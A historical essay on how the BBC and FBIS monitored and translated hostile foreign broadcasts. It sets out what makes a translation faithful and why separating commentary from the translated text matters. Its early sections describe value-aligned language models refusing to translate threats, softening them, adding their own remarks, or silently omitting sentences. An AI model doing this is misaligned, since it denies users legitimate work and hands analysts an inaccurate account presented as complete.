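# Translating hostile propaganda faithfully: broadcast monitoring and the move to language models

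## What is broadcast monitoring, and what makes a translation faithful?

Broadcast monitoring is the systematic listening to and reading of foreign media to report their content to governments or newsrooms. It is a form of open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material. A linguist called a monitor listens to a broadcast, then transcribes and translates the parts that seem worth passing on. Much of this material is hostile and contains threats and insults, often aimed at the country the monitor works for. An official who does not know the source language has to trust that the English matches what the broadcaster said. Language models can now do the translating, but many are trained to avoid threatening or hateful text, so they may decline to translate a hostile broadcast, tone it down or add remarks of their own.

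### Why governments listen

In the 1930s shortwave radio let governments talk directly to other countries' populations. According to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*, Germany's shortwave transmitting capacity rose from 4 kilowatts in 1930 to 280 in 1940. Britain objected to Italy's inflammatory Arabic broadcasts to British colonies in the Near East until a 1938 accord ended them. Governments targeted by foreign broadcasts wanted to know what their own people were hearing. According to Roop's *Foreign Broadcast Information Service History, Part I* (1969), France jammed Berlin radio at home but still needed to know what Berlin was saying, so it listened from Switzerland.

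The other reason for monitoring was information. War closes embassies and cuts off correspondents, so an enemy's radio may be one of the few sources left. It can also be the fastest. In October 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced on Moscow radio that he had ordered the missile bases in Cuba dismantled. British monitors picked up the broadcast, the text went to Washington by wire, and President Kennedy replied before the official copy reached him, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' entry *British Broadcasting Corporation*.

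Two services did most of this work in English. The BBC set up its Monitoring Service in August 1939, just over a week before Britain entered the war. *Tracing Global History through the BBC Monitoring Service* (2022) describes its job as making transcripts and summaries of hostile broadcasts for the British government and its intelligence services. BBC newsrooms also used them. By 2016, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Open Source Stupidity* (2016), BBC Monitoring covered 150 countries in 100 languages, and its customers included the Ministry of Defence, the Foreign Office, the intelligence agencies and private subscribers.

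The American service dates from 26 February 1941, when the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated domestic radio, received $150,000 from President Roosevelt's emergency fund to listen to foreign broadcasts. It began as the Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service and soon became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS). According to the CIA, FBIS's wartime customers were the Departments of State, War and Navy and the Office of Strategic Services, an intelligence agency. The CIA's immediate forerunner took over FBIS in 1946, and the Open Source Center replaced FBIS in 2005. The British and American services have divided the world between them since the 1940s, and in 2016 the American side covered about three quarters of it.

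### From broadcast to report

The work runs through selection, transcription, translation, editing, distribution and analysis, though the order slips in practice.

Selection begins with the choice of which stations to record, before anyone has understood the broadcasts. In early 1941 American radio engineers made that choice alone. Later, once the translators and analysts knew the programmes, they asked for some and dropped others. Monitors then choose items within a broadcast. McMaster University Library, which holds the BBC reports, says specialists made a further selection after translation, when they chose what to publish. According to Readex, a publisher of historical archives, the BBC took in more than 1.5 million words a day in 32 languages in the middle of the war, and sent out about 30,000 of them, or 2%, as "flashes", the most urgent messages. Other material reached readers more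 slowly, but later stages cannot restore what selection has dropped.

Transcription is slow. Leszek Luszowicz, one of the former BBC monitors in Imperial War Museums' *Listening to the World*, estimated that three minutes of broadcast took an hour, and longer when reception was poor. For big speeches, the BBC used a team. One monitor typed a running summary while colleagues each worked through about five minutes of tape to produce the full account. The Americans found that many applicants who could translate could not do so from a recording full of static. But recordings also allowed a second linguist to check the English against the original broadcast.

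From October 1941, the more skilled American translators listened to programmes over a telephone line and typed summaries as they listened. Such a summary differs from a translation, and readers need to know which one they are reading.

Editors then prepared the text for release under their service's rules. The Americans wanted a report editor to have a graduate degree in foreign affairs plus three years of cable editing or two as a foreign correspondent. Distribution depended on urgency and on the customer. A BBC monitor with an urgent item typed it on a stack of paper and carbons and ran with it to the newsroom. In Washington, the American service had two wires because one intelligence office wanted summaries and the State Department wanted the texts of significant items. A printed Daily Report, first issued on 18 November 1941, went to 87 offices and included both summaries and texts.

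In the last step, analysts work out what the broadcaster intends and what has changed since last week. Harold Graves, who organised the American service in its first months, planned to classify and count the references in foreign broadcasts to track shifts in propaganda. Such counts are reliable only if the translation is. If one translator writes "lackeys" and another writes "authorities" for the same word, the count will show a change of line that never happened. In Britain, the boundary between reporting and analysis was less settled. The Museum of Broadcast Communications describes a service that "simply reports words without any gloss", while the Defence Committee includes analysis among the service's products, and former monitors disagreed about how far their work was intelligence.

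### The parts of fidelity

A translation is faithful to the extent that it keeps the source's content, force, tone and attribution, and marks anything added or left out. The closest official wording comes from the Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR), whose skill scales serve as guidelines for US government translators. Under its 2012 standard for recorded speech, a translation should convey the source's full content and meaning, as well as its style and register, "without additions and omissions". The standard does not mention force or attribution by name, but a definition of fidelity for propaganda should list both separately.

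Take an invented example. A state radio station broadcasts a sentence that a careful translator would put into English like this:

> The General Staff declares that if the lackeys in Port Varo admit one more foreign warship, our missiles will burn their harbour to the waterline.

Content is who will do what to whom, and where. A translation in which the missiles hit the warship would get the content wrong, and most people would call it a mistranslation. A translation can fail in the other parts while its content is still roughly right.

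| Part broken | Faulty rendering | What the reader gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Force | The General Staff declares that if the lackeys in Port Varo admit one more foreign warship, our missiles *could* burn their harbour to the waterline. | A commitment to strike looks like a reminder that the missiles exist. |
| Tone | The General Staff declares that if the *authorities* in Port Varo admit one more foreign warship, our missiles will *destroy* their harbour. | The threat survives but the contempt has gone, as if the station accepted the other government as legitimate. |
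| Attribution | *Our commentator* declares that if the lackeys in Port Varo admit one more foreign warship, our missiles will burn their harbour to the waterline. | A statement by the military command becomes one pundit's opinion. |
| Completeness | The General Staff declares that our missiles will burn the harbour of the lackeys in Port Varo to the waterline. | The condition has vanished, and a threat becomes the announcement of an attack. |
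| No unmarked additions | The General Staff declares that if the lackeys in Port Varo admit one more foreign warship, our missiles will burn their harbour to the waterline. *Only dialogue can protect civilians on both sides.* | The reader credits the station with the last sentence and sees an opening for talks. |

Four of these translations make the station look milder than it was, but the omission makes it look more dangerous. Cutting hostile text therefore doesn't reliably make a station look milder. All five are good English, and a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt them.

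The ILR scale for written translation, which runs from 0 to 5, includes propaganda tracts among the texts a level 3 translator can handle, but it places the ability to capture tone and register at level 4. A service that hired level 3 translators could expect them to convey what a diatribe says but only part of its tone and register.

### Literal and fluent translations

Keeping close to the words does not by itself make a translation faithful. The same ILR scale places word-by-word transfer at level 1, where the product needs constant review, and requires a successful translation to convey implicit as well as explicit meaning. Suppose the station's idiom for total destruction had been, literally, "until the fish eat ash". An English version that gave only those words would leave the reader unsure whether they were a threat or a proverb.

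A faithful translation also keeps the source's errors. After the British election of 2010, an Iranian report claimed that the vote had ended in a bloodbath. Chris Greenway of BBC Monitoring worked out that a British report had probably called the election a shambles, and the Iranians had taken the word in its old sense of a slaughterhouse. If a monitor had quietly changed the word back to "shambles", the translation would have described the election more accurately but misreported what Iranians had heard. The explanation belongs in a marked note, which is a comment by a monitor or editor that is visibly set off from the translated text.

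Fluency is how natural the translation reads in the target language. The psychologist John B. Carroll measured fluency and faithfulness separately in a test for ALPAC, a US advisory committee on language processing, published as *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966). He used six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Raters first scored single sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without seeing the original. Then they read the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much they learned from it that they had not learned from the translation. The more they learned, the less faithful the translation. A score of zero meant that the translator had added meanings that the original lacked.

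Carroll found that the two scores were almost perfectly correlated, differing on only a few sentences. The machine translations averaged between 4.7 and 5.7 for intelligibility, compared with 8.3 for the best human translation, and the clumsier translations were also less accurate. A reader in 1966 could therefore reasonably treat clumsy English as a sign of inaccuracy. Readers still seem to do this. In a survey reported in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), people reacted strongly to clumsy machine translations and much less to inaccurate ones. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 452 visitors to a public museum and found that those who did not know both languages often relied on machine translation too much, partly because they had no way of evaluating it. Most officials who read monitoring reports don't know both languages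 either, so they can't evaluate the translations.

### From rules to language models

Clumsy wording has become a weaker sign of a wrong translation as machine translation has changed. The earliest systems were rule-based, meaning that the program applied dictionaries and grammar rules written by people. When a word was missing or a rule did not fit, the problem tended to be visible in the output. Statistical systems, as *Dual-branch Prompting for Multimodal Machine Translation* (Wang et al., 2025) summarises them, took their matches from large collections of texts that existed in both languages. In effect, the program calculated which English phrase most often corresponded to a given foreign one, and which string of phrases looked most like ordinary English.

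Neural translation replaced the tables of phrases with a single network, trained end to end on pairs of source and translation. A technique called attention lets the network weigh which parts of the source matter most for each word it produces. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) traces how the transformer, the design beneath today's language models, grew out of this work on translation. A neural system's output reads smoothly whether or not it is accurate, so its mistakes are harder to notice.

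Developers first train a general language model to predict words across a very large body of text, then train it further for particular uses. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) calls these steps pretraining and fine-tuning. Translation is one of many things such a model can do when asked in ordinary language. Users can also give it instructions about names or style, which older systems could not follow. But the broadcast reaches the model as part of a conversation, and the model has to translate a threat rather than respond to it, although most of its training as an assistant has taught it to respond to what it reads.

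General language models now compete directly with systems built for translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes using general models to enter all 23 translation directions at WMT, the field's yearly contest. The models drafted a series of candidate translations, then voted between them in pairs. Google brought its general model Gemini into Google Translate in December 2025 (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). A dedicated translation model, meaning one trained mainly to translate, may also be built from a general one. Google's *TranslateGemma*, for example, keeps abilities of the general model Gemma 3, so the label "translation model" is not enough to show what other training a system has had.

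Preference training matters most here. The developer collects two or more answers to the same request, and people, or another model working from written rules, pick the best one. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the one picked. In a common version, a second network learns to predict the raters' choices, and its scores guide the first model's training. If the rules tell raters to prefer answers without threats or abuse, the model learns to avoid them too. The result is a value-aligned language model, meaning one given further training to follow human preferences and its developer's rules on harmful content.

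That procedure won't necessarily distinguish a user who wants to threaten a harbour from an analyst who wants to know that someone else has threatened it, unless the developer includes examples of both. A model refuses when it declines to translate all or part of a text. If it declines the whole broadcast, the analyst sees the gap and can send the text to a human. If it leaves out one sentence and translates the rest without marking the omission, the analyst gets fluent English with a piece missing, as in the fourth row of the table.

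## How did the BBC and the American service turn enemy broadcasts into English text?

The BBC and FBIS both had several ways to put a broadcast into English. The same speech might go out as a two-line flash, then as a running summary and, some hours later, as a full translation. Which version a customer received usually depended on speed and space.

### A bulletin at Caversham

From 1943 the BBC's monitors worked at Caversham Park, west of London. A monitor listened through headphones while a machine much like a Dictaphone recorded the programme. According to Christopher Cross in *Radio News* (1946), as soon as the programme ended, the monitor went to an office called the Information Bureau "to confess", which meant reporting every item to a supervisor. The supervisor knew what each department needed and decided how the monitor should treat each item.

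Flashes went by teleprinter to 19 government and BBC departments. When Mussolini fell, a monitor heard the news in Italian at 22:51 and the BBC's news department had it at 22:53. Two minutes left no time to polish a translation, but a flash only had to get the fact and its source right.

According to Cross, by the time Germany surrendered the monitors were translating only about 300,000 of the 1.25 million words they heard each day. A printed daily digest carried about 100,000 of the translated words. So a customer who wanted to know what came before or after a quoted sentence might find that nobody had translated it.

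The BBC divided the tape of a leader's speech among a team of monitors. Former monitors told Imperial War Museums that every three minutes of speech took an hour's work, so a two-hour speech would have taken one person forty hours. But if the speaker repeated a phrase an hour later, a different monitor might choose different English for it.

Sometimes the person recording a broadcast and the people translating it were in different cities. In 1991, as the Somali government was collapsing, a single erratic transmitter in Mogadishu carried most of the news about it. Chris Greenway of BBC Monitoring stood on a roof in Mombasa, on the Kenyan coast, to record the station, then ran to a telephone and played the recording to Somali-speaking colleagues in Nairobi. They translated the first announcement that President Siad Barre had fled. No other outlet had the broadcast, so news reports around the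 world relied on their translation of Greenway's recording.

By the end of the twentieth century, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, the BBC was retraining its monitors, partly to improve their English, so that they could send copy straight to the newsroom or to customers without an editor. Customers got the material sooner, but a second person no longer read it first.

### A Hitler speech in Washington

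In the summer of 1941, a station wagon carried recordings from a listening post in Maryland to the American service's Washington office, making several trips a day by the end of the summer. According to Roop, after a telephone line replaced the wagon in October, the service gave the title of monitor, and higher pay, only to translators who could produce an accurate and readable summary as soon as the programme ended. Xerox's *Concept of Operation*, a later design for computer workstations at FBIS, still lists the running summary among the functions of a workstation in a field bureau.

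There was wide demand for the full text of enemy leaders' speeches. By October 1942 FBIS could put the complete text of a two-hour Hitler speech on its main wire within four to six hours. At the BBC monitors' pace, that would have taken seven to ten people working at once. If Hitler spoke at night, officials had copies on their desks when their offices opened. These texts often corrected false impressions from earlier, fragmentary news reports.

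Some customers' demands conflicted. The Office of War Information, the American wartime propaganda agency, insisted on summaries of Japanese broadcasts. The head of the FBIS station in Portland, Oregon, complained that his few Japanese linguists spent nearly all their time on these and could not translate important texts in time. An editor from Portland who visited Washington in March 1942 brought back a different request, for monitors to add their own observations, such as whether and how much a crowd applauded. Applause can matter as much as a sentence of the speech, but a report of it is the monitor's own description, so it belongs in a marked note.

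Cable costs also affected what officials read. FBIS editors in London chose items from the BBC's output and cabled them to Washington under a daily limit of 9,000 words, which headquarters raised to 15,000 in July 1943 and 18,000 a year later. In May 1944, when Washington was about to cut its own European monitoring, the London chief warned his staff that they would have to send more summaries and excerpts instead of full texts. A German broadcast might therefore reach Washington as a summary even if its wording mattered.

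Other losses were accidental. FBIS headquarters sent its field bureaus regular letters of praise, complaint and instruction. The acting chief noted in FBIS's *Letter of Instruction* of 14 March 1958 that several long items for the BBC had carried the right routing mark on the first part only, so the later parts probably never arrived. The chief complained in the *Letter of Instruction* of 16 October 1958 that a bureau had stopped covering Moscow's Persian-language programmes during a monitor's two-week leave without promptly telling headquarters. An analyst who didn't know about the leave could have mistaken the gap in monitoring for a change in Moscow's broadcasts.

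### Guesses and second hearings

The finished English text shows little of how the monitor produced it, so Rudd and Fraser (2000), in *Voice Linguists on the Record*, asked five professional transcribers in Britain to keep a log while they worked. The transcribers had between four months and thirty years of experience. Each wrote an English summary of the same five-minute Russian news item from 1989, about the satirist Vladimir Voinovich.

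All five listened to the whole item first, then made notes, went back to the difficult places and wrote the summary last. They spent most of their time working out what the speakers had said. One searched fourteen dictionaries at once for the root of a half-heard word, and another had a glossary sorted by the ends of words. A third would go past a puzzling phrase and then rewind a little at a time, to hear the sounds divided differently and get rid of a wrong first idea. One admitted that guesses about a missing word were often wrong, but said it was impossible to work without some hypothesis.

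They also used sounds other than words, such as the unsteady volume and applause that suggested a speaker at a podium. All of them worked out that there were three speakers, and one realised that Voinovich was answering questions that the broadcaster had cut. This deduction was useful, but a faithful report would have to mark it as the transcriber's own because the questions were not in the broadcast. The five people's notes on themselves show that guessing is a normal part of the job. They can't show how often professional guesses go wrong, and Rudd and Fraser did not score the summaries for accuracy.

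Replaying a recording does not always reveal what a sound was. In 1989 a BBC monitor following a live rally by the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu heard what sounded like a scream, and then the relay went silent. Staff replayed the recording repeatedly and alerted the BBC's correspondent in Central Europe, but nobody ever identified the sound. Ceaușescu fell from power soon after the rally.

The BBC could mark its doubts in the transcript. *The Scope of FBIS and BBC Open-Source Media Coverage, 1979–2008* (Leetaru, 2010) describes a short BBC transcript from Malaysia with numerous monitor's comments where the transcription was unclear. In another report, BBC staff added comments to show who was speaking in each passage. Without such marked notes, a reader would mistake an uncertain passage for a reliable one.

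Editors and customers could also ask a bureau to listen to a passage again. If the query was about a number, FBIS wanted the bureau to repeat the entire group of figures and confirm it where appropriate, since a single corrected digit is easy to put in the wrong place. In October 1958 the chief told bureaus to settle doubts about wording themselves, because their editors could talk to the monitor and compare other transmissions of the same item, perhaps in other languages. Otherwise the wire staff and the Daily Report staff in Washington would correct the English separately, and customers would get two versions of one broadcast.

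### Labels and source lines

An official could judge a report only by knowing what kind of report it was. The 1958 letters and Leetaru's account describe six forms.

| Form | What the customer received | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| FYI | Early notice that a station had carried something important | The wording |
| Brief | The facts of an item without its padding | Tone and stock phrases |
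| Summary | The main points in the service's own English | The exact terms of a threat or an offer |
| Excerpt | The portions relevant to a subject that customers followed | What came before and after |
| Text | The whole item | Words that the monitor could not hear |
| Roundup | Themes from several commentaries | The full argument of any one of them |

FBIS tried to ensure that important material was not sent only in the shorter forms. In October 1958, the chief wrote that a speech that deserved an early notice almost always deserved a full text too. He complained that the West Coast bureau had sent major news as briefs, including the Japanese foreign minister's press conference on the Taiwan Strait crisis. He also asked editors to label longer versions of items they had already sent, so that the Daily Report would not print them as new. And he warned against roundups that led with "juicy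 quotes" from a minor source and put the most important commentary lower down. Such a roundup would give readers the wrong idea of the day's propaganda even if every quotation in it was accurate.

Monitors attributed reports mainly through the source line, which gave the station and language and sometimes the time and intended audience. For example, one BBC report from January 1998 came from a Romanian-language broadcast by Romanian Radio in Bucharest at 1700 GMT. The audience matters because a government may speak differently to its own citizens than to foreigners. FBIS monitors also labelled editorials and commentaries at the start of a report so that readers would not mistake a columnist's opinion for news.

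The two services shared material but never fully agreed on how to label it. In June 1975 a joint working group proposed nine common rules for source lines. FBIS (1975) accepted three outright, rejected two, and amended or had reservations about the other four. One of the rejected rules would have removed the word "domestic" from television source lines. FBIS used the word to mark official broadcasts, as in "Tokyo Domestic Television", and left it out, as in "Lima Television", when it did not know whether a station was official or private. Removing it would have worked in Europe, where the state ran nearly all television, but elsewhere readers could no longer have told official broadcasts from private ones.

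FBIS also refused to name every destination of a news agency's transmissions, because some source lines would have become absurdly long. For broadcasts, it named a target audience only when that "serves a purpose", so a station may still have had a target audience when FBIS named none.

### Agreed renderings

To keep its terms consistent, FBIS told its Far Eastern bureaus in October 1958 to always translate the Chinese *hsien* as "county" and *hsiang* as "township", the words China's own news agency usually used in its English service. Otherwise, readers might have thought that two names for one district referred to two places.

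By 1993 FBIS had a Terminology Committee, whose members knew all the major languages it covered, and a magazine for translators. One issue, FBIS's *No Uncertain Terms* (1993), shows that translating even a single word could be a political choice. The Spanish *popular* can mean either "popular" or "people's". FBIS told translators to prefer "people's" in most names connected with Shining Path, the Maoist insurgents in Peru, because it reflected the group's ideology. They were to keep "popular" for the group's women's and youth movements, where "people's" would have been awkward or confusing, and for Peru's ordinary parties.

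FBIS normally used place names approved by the US Board on Geographic Names, but it made exceptions for some disputed places. For Kosovo, translators were to follow the source, using "Kosova" and "Prishtina" for an Albanian report and "Kosovo" and "Pristina" for a Serbo-Croatian one, because each spelling implied something about whose province it was. But FBIS always used the Serbo-Croatian form in its own headlines, so someone who skimmed the headlines would not have known when an Albanian source had used a different name.

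The guidance also covered insults and oaths. A list of South Asian terms defined *chamcha* as a derogatory word meaning roughly "stooge", so that translators would keep the contempt. The same issue reprinted an article by M. Launer of Florida State University about the official American translation of a Soviet fighter pilot's exclamation as "Fiddlesticks". Launer advised translators that "the emotional content of an epithet is more important than the dictionary meaning".

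### Why FBIS did not want word-for-word translation

The advice on oaths fitted a wider policy of translating into idiomatic English. In March 1958 headquarters criticised its Mediterranean bureau for "word for word" translation that produced awkward, unidiomatic English, and gave a press review of 1 March as the example to avoid. The bureau was also sending more Greek material than the Daily Report editors could handle. The BBC took a similar view of translation. Mike Hollow, who had organised its Soviet monitoring, wrote in 1989 that monitors had to produce "a full and accurate translation on paper" in good, idiomatic English.

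Headquarters also wanted less copy, so it asked bureaus to send excerpts and summaries of "noncritical" material instead of full texts, and to use editor's notes to help condense it. Brevity helped officials because the Daily Report had limited space, and a long translation of something minor could delay more useful material or keep it from reaching them.

Headquarters also gave the Okinawa and West Coast bureaus a sample, a brief about the Chinese province of Shensi with brackets round the words that an editor could cut. In the original, a provincial congress appealed "to the masses" to give "wholehearted" support to units of the People's Liberation Army in the capital. Without the bracketed words, it appealed for support of the army units. The cuts also removed "People's" from the name of the congress and "Chinese Communist" from the name of the party committee.

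A reader of the brief still learns who appealed and for what, and FBIS stated explicitly that a brief should provide factual data without padding. "Wholehearted" was very likely a stock phrase that appeared whenever the army came up, and most officials reading about Shensi in 1958 would not have minded its absence.

But the cuts mainly hurt people who compare one week's propaganda with another's. "To the masses" identifies the audience, and without it the congress could have been addressing officials. "Wholehearted" adds to the force of the appeal. Stock phrases are useful to an analyst because they seldom vary. If Chinese radio stopped using "wholehearted" one month, the change might or might not mean something, but nobody working from briefs could notice it, because the editors had removed the word from every earlier report.

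Headquarters did not ask editors to mark where they had cut such words. In practice the label "brief" had to serve as the warning, and it worked only if readers knew what a brief left out. FBIS did have a safeguard for important material. When the Daily Report had space only for summaries of speeches at China's National People's Congress, FBIS gave the fuller versions a special distribution. The system therefore relied on an editor in the field recognising that day which words would later matter.

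Editors made a similar judgement about material that stations had transmitted in English. The FBIS Editorial Handbook let them revise noncritical items, and in October 1958 the chief complained that they were not doing it enough. Smoothing clumsy English made the wire easier to read, but it also removed evidence of the words a government had itself chosen, often for foreign officials. The handbook limited such changes, but the limits also depended on someone correctly deciding that an item was noncritical.

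### What the archives show

Leetaru's study lets readers see how often the services changed their English text after publication. The FBIS data came from CDs that the service sent to American libraries. The CDs hold 4,393,121 reports, nearly all from July 1993 to June 2004. For the BBC, Leetaru used 4,694,122 reports from the Summary of World Broadcasts for 1979 to 2008, taken from the LexisNexis database.

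About 46% of the FBIS reports, or roughly two million, came from English-language originals. Nobody translated these, so their accuracy depends on how the editors handled the English. Excerpts averaged about 5.6% of reports a year, which Leetaru took as a sign that the archive was well suited to counting words and themes. That is reasonable, but the figure can't show how many of the other reports were complete, because editors could also shorten an item by summarising it. The archive also leaves out any broadcast that no monitor selected.

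Reissued reports made up only about 1 to 2% of FBIS's daily output. Some were mistakes, such as a 5,530-word report that came out again later the same day without its last 731 words. Other reissues changed the meaning. In a January 2001 translation from a Slovak newspaper, the first version concerned the fate of NATO's "enlargement" and the second the fate of the "Alliance itself", so at least one misstated what the newspaper wrote. The two versions had separate identification numbers and nothing linked them, so a reader who had the first would not have known that FBIS had changed it. By contrast, a corrected report from 1998 began with a note that identified the original, and further notes in the text explained the changes.

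The BBC archive contained far more repetition, with nearly a million duplicate reports. About 700,000 of them were simple copies from March 2001 to December 2002. The earlier duplicates, from January 1998 to March 2001, were reports that BBC staff had reissued after revising the English. Leetaru found these by comparing the words in every pair of reports from the same day and counting two as duplicates if they overlapped by 90% or more. On average, 42% of the reports in that period were duplicates, with a peak of nearly 65% in January 2001.

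Many of the revisions were small. The BBC's report of the Romanian Radio broadcast first appeared on 25 January 1998, the day after the broadcast. A day later the BBC issued a new version with seven changes to the body, affecting nearly 4% of the text. One changed "make the reform" to "carry out reforms". This was ordinary editing to improve the English, and the comments that identified the speakers made the attribution clearer. The 42% is therefore not an error rate, because a high rate of revision could reflect either careful editors or careless first drafts. The 90% threshold also means that the pairs found are nearly alike.

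The count missed more heavily rewritten reports, but Leetaru found examples by reading. The Malaysian report with the unclear passages, about rice prices, first appeared as a 93-word transcript. Nine days later the BBC reissued it as a 50-word paraphrase. The BBC also paraphrased a 303-word report on a Russian tax law after six days, cutting nearly half its length. In both cases it removed the heading "Text of Report", which marked a full transcript.

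Removing the heading was honest, since the new versions were no longer full texts. But someone who found only the later version could not see how much had been cut, and a smooth paraphrase can hide the places where the monitor had been unsure. Both originals were in English, according to the study's own notes, so the changes are evidence about editing and cannot show how the BBC treated a foreign text, although Leetaru describes them as changes from literal translation to paraphrase.

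Leetaru says both services produced very high-quality translations that often capture the tone and nuance of the original. The study does not test this, because it compares English versions only with each other. The duplication rate would have been the same if a translator had always rendered the word for "lackeys" as "authorities" and no editor had revised it.

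## How was analysts' commentary kept apart from the translated text?

An official reading a monitoring report needed to know which words came from the broadcaster and which came from the monitoring service. FBIS marked its own notes in the text, published its analysis separately from the translated Daily Report, and assigned translation and analysis to different staff. The BBC also published some analysis separately, but its daily reports often included expert comment.

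### Notes on the page

In October 1959 FBIS told its Mediterranean bureau when to note crowd noise. Middle Eastern stations often relayed speeches and trials at which people shouted slogans, chanted or read poems aloud. When such an interruption had "definite political overtones", the editor was to say so in a note. Someone in the bureau had to decide whether a chant was political, so even a note describing a sound could contain a judgement. But the note was marked, so a reader who distrusted the judgement could ignore it and still rely on the text of the speech.

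The same letter dealt with jamming, deliberate interference with a transmission. If a foreign station complained of jamming, a bureau could send the item without checking the complaint, because its only duty was to report accurately what the station had said. But if FBIS staff themselves believed someone was jamming a station, they needed technical confirmation before reporting it. Ordinary interference can sound much like jamming, and monitors and editors had caused embarrassment by using the word loosely.

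During the war, members of the public also received broadcast reports with a warning attached. German and Japanese stations read out the names of American prisoners to attract listeners in the United States. According to Roop, FBIS sent the families about 2,700 telegrams a month until August 1944. In each one, FBIS told the family that an enemy broadcast had named the man as a prisoner, that such broadcasts were meant to win an audience for propaganda, and that the Army or Navy was checking the report. Byron Price, the head of wartime censorship, had earlier objected to a government agency "distributing enemy propaganda". The telegrams partly met his objection, because FBIS passed on the names without vouching for the reports.

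Notes and labels worked less well when editors misused them. Bureaus were supposed to use an FYI to tell headquarters how a station had treated a subject, but in 1959 they sometimes used it to send the text of an item. A reader expecting a description could then mistake the station's words for the editor's.

The opposite mistake was possible in a roundup, because the wording was the editor's own. In March 1958 FBIS complained that roundup writers in London had called Yugoslavia a member of the "socialist bloc", although it did not belong with the other communist countries. If a station had used the phrase, it would have been evidence of its government's attitude to Yugoslavia. In this case it was an editor's error, but a reader might not have been able to tell whose phrase it was.

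### Who should interpret the broadcasts?

American monitoring grew out of analysis. Princeton University opened a listening centre in November 1939 to study the political and psychological aims of foreign broadcasts, with little interest in their immediate news content. Its director, Harold Graves, went on to organise the American service. In May 1941 he wrote that scientific study was necessary because the methods and aims of propaganda mostly "do not appear on the surface of the material". On this view, a translation gave officials only the surface, and an analyst had to add what the broadcaster had not said.

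Lloyd Free, who became the service's director in June 1941, knew the BBC's methods and cared at least as much about reporting broadcasts quickly and directly as about analyzing them. By September 1941 the service was issuing two daily digests of broadcasts and, as a separate publication, a daily analysis. In December, soon after the Daily Report began, the analysts switched to a weekly review. An official could therefore read a translation days before reading an analyst's interpretation of it.

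The staff were also divided, and by the end of 1941 the service had a Translation Section, a Report Section for the editors and an Analysis Section. Graves and Free wanted analysts of doctoral standard in social psychology or political science, and they chose Goodwin Watson, a social psychologist from Columbia University, to lead them. A senior analyst could start on $5,600 a year, compared with $2,300 for many translators. The new field stations in Oregon and Puerto Rico were to be modelled on the Washington office, but without analysts.

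The linguists who listened to Tokyo radio worked on the other side of the country from the analysts who interpreted it. The distance made it harder for an analyst's theory to influence a translation, but it also left the analysts dependent on whatever the monitoring staff chose to send them. In March 1942 Watson told the Oregon office that its Chinese and Russian copy was far too thin for the analysts to work from.

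After Pearl Harbor, analysis lost its priority. Before the attack, Graves had written a statement of purposes with propaganda first and news last. In January 1942 Free swapped the two. By March the service had filled only 17 of the 37 posts planned for analysts, their assistants and trainees, and that autumn the Bureau of the Budget refused to pay for more.

Customers also disagreed about whose analysis they wanted. Military officials told FBIS that they put little value on its analysis and wanted every item of intelligence it could find. In the summer of 1942, the Coordinator of Inter-American Affairs, whose office broadcast to Latin America, asked FBIS for a daily analysis of Latin American radio. Early the next year, the office asked FBIS to stop because the office's own staff were now writing one. FBIS continued because the State Department and others used its analysis.

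The worst dispute was with the Office of War Information (OWI). FBIS analysts wanted to supply OWI with arguments to use against enemy propaganda, but they were few and had other departments to serve. OWI set up its own analysis branch, and the two groups duplicated each other's work. They began to meet weekly, without much success. In February 1943 Theodore Newcomb, Watson's deputy, wrote that relations were "far from the best". Watson had already proposed moving FBIS analysts into the offices that used their findings. He wrote that many of those offices would rather take the raw material from FBIS and control "the full process of the analysis" themselves.

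Under a settlement in April 1943, OWI's research bureau agreed to rely on FBIS for the analysis of radio broadcasts, and the FBIS analysts moved into OWI's building. Graves said that they would "function as an integral part of OWI" while keeping their other duties. The move took them further from the translators and closer to the people who wrote American propaganda. This was convenient for OWI, but it gave other departments reason to wonder whose needs the analysis served.

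The monitoring stayed outside OWI. Milton Eisenhower, OWI's assistant chief, told a congressional inquiry that OWI had never wanted to take over FBIS. He reasoned that OWI would have monopolised the service and made it useless to other departments. Roop agrees, arguing that under OWI the monitors would have concentrated on propaganda broadcasts and neglected information that the armed services and the State Department needed. Roop worked for FBIS from 1942 to 1966 and had reason to favour its independence, but Eisenhower had no such reason and came to the same view.

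### The Radio Propaganda Branch

By 1958 FBIS had an Editorial Branch, which oversaw the translated reports, and a Radio Propaganda Branch, which analysed foreign broadcasts. The Radio Propaganda Branch published five reports in February 1958, two of them to support National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that American intelligence agencies prepared for policymakers. One was about the Chinese Communist Party's course between "rightist" and "leftist" extremes, for an estimate of China's prospects to 1961. The other described how Moscow radio had become cooler towards Guatemala's new president, for an estimate on Guatemala. The FBIS letter records why the branch wrote these studies, but it doesn't show how much they influenced the estimates.

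The division of labour had become less strict since 1941, and field bureaus that supplied translations were now also doing research for the analysts. Staff at the German bureau had studied Soviet broadcasts to troops for one of the February reports, and staff in Saigon had gathered material for another on a dispute between North Vietnamese writers and the Communist Party.

FBIS did not want to divide the source material between analysts and other readers. Some bureaus were marking their answers to the branch's questions "RPB ONLY", which kept them from other readers. Headquarters told the bureaus to reserve the label for material that nobody else would want, because the Daily Report could usually use the answers too. The rule also helped the Daily Report's readers check analysts' conclusions against the translations, although the letter does not give this as a reason.

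Analyses and translations sometimes went out together. In September 1959 the branch sent several analyses over the FBIS wire, which also carried translations. One listed what the Soviet news agency TASS had distorted or omitted in its version of Khrushchev's answers to American journalists. FBIS listed these items under propaganda analysis in its monthly letter and recorded which analyst was responsible for each. But a customer reading the wire as it came in would have needed a clear label on the item itself to tell it from a translation.

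### BBC monitors and intelligence

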